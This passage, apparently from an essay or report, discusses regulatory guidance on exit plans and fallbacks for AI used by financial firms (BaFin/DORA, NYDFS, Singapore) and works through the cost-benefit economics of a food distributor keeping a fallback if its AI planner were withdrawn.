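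BaFin's guidance of December 2025 explains how DORA applies to AI. For important uses, it recommends that firms make sure they can export models, training data and settings, agree on the formats before signing a contract, and regularly store copies outside the cloud provider. It also advises them to rehearse events such as a cloud failure or trouble with a subcontractor, and DORA requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year. BaFin warns that a provider's proprietary AI features can make leaving slower and more expensive. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding.

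Supervisors elsewhere have moved in a similar direction, mostly out of concern about cyberattacks:

- In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms test for several systems failing at once, because continuity plans often assume that only one will.
- New York's financial regulator asked firms in May 2026 to map their dependencies and coordinate with critical suppliers, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* (2026). By September it also wanted them to find where several critical functions rely on one provider, as Pape (2026) reports in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*.
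- Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all forms of AI in financial institutions, with requirements that take effect in 2027 and 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The proposed version included contingency planning for AI bought from other companies, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

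US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

A bank may have an exit plan that it can't carry out. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that a bank may have every right to end a contract and still be stuck with the service. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) says early inspections led by the European Central Bank often found exit strategies that were too general or untested, though Orbiq sells compliance software and has an interest in saying so. A bank also can't rehearse working without an AI model that it can't switch off. Crosman (2026) reports in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a Wolters Kluwer study found 72 percent of banks lacked "kill switches" for AI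 models and a way to report their failures. Wolters Kluwer is also a compliance supplier, so its finding calls for the same caution.

A grocery distributor has no such duties under DORA. Most of the requirements would suit it, but they would protect it mainly against losing one supplier. If every distributor's exit plan names the same two alternatives, the plans will all fail when the distributors need to switch at the same time.

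### What a fallback is worth to one firm

Suppose a fallback costs a firm 0.5 percent of its revenue each year, and the AI system has a 5 percent chance of being withdrawn in any year. The fallback pays for itself if it would save more than

0.5% ÷ 5% = 10% of annual revenue

in a withdrawal. The result depends heavily on the probability, which nobody knows well.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Saving needed to justify the fallback |
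|---|---|
| 1% | 50% of annual revenue |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |

Losing 10 percent of revenue would be enormous for a wholesaler. UNFI's cyberattack reduced its earnings by at most $50 million, about 0.16 percent of its annual sales of about $32 billion. If such an attack had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, preventing all of that loss would be worth $2.5 million a year, while a fallback costing 0.5 percent of revenue would cost $160 million. Lost sales also overstate what a fallback would save, because a distributor that sells less buys less. Each dollar of lost sales reduced UNFI's earnings by only about 10 to 12 cents.

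A company that permanently lost its planner and had no working substitute could lose far more than UNFI did, including its customers. But an expensive fallback makes sense for a thin-margin distributor only if a withdrawal could threaten its survival. Cheaper measures, such as nightly exports and regular tests of the old software, are much easier to justify. At a cost of 0.01 percent of revenue, they need to save only 0.2 percent to be worthwhile.

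This calculation leaves out customers' losses, which after NotPetya were four times as large as the affected firms' own. Suppose a fallback would prevent losses equal to 15 percent of the distributor's revenue, 3 points of them borne by the distributor and 12 by its supermarkets. At a 5 percent annual chance of withdrawal, the fallback is worth 0.75 percent of revenue a year to the whole group but only 0.15 percent to the distributor. If it costs 0.5 percent a year, the distributor won't buy it, even though the group's expected savings exceed the cost.

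The supermarkets could in principle pay the difference, but they can't easily check whether a fallback works until they need it. They could also demand compensation for missed deliveries, but a distributor that goes bankrupt won't pay it. Contracts further up the chain may also leave the distributor to cover the losses. NEPIC quotes supplier terms that exclude liability for a customer's losses, including lost profits, when the service is suspended. A rival without a fallback can also charge slightly less, and in food distribution a 0.5 percent difference can decide a contract.

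If regulators withdraw a whole class of planners, a firm with a good fallback can keep delivering and take customers from rivals that can't. But its planner may also be the first that a regulator is willing to switch off, since doing so would cause little disruption. Requiring every firm that uses a planner to maintain and test a fallback would remove that disadvantage.
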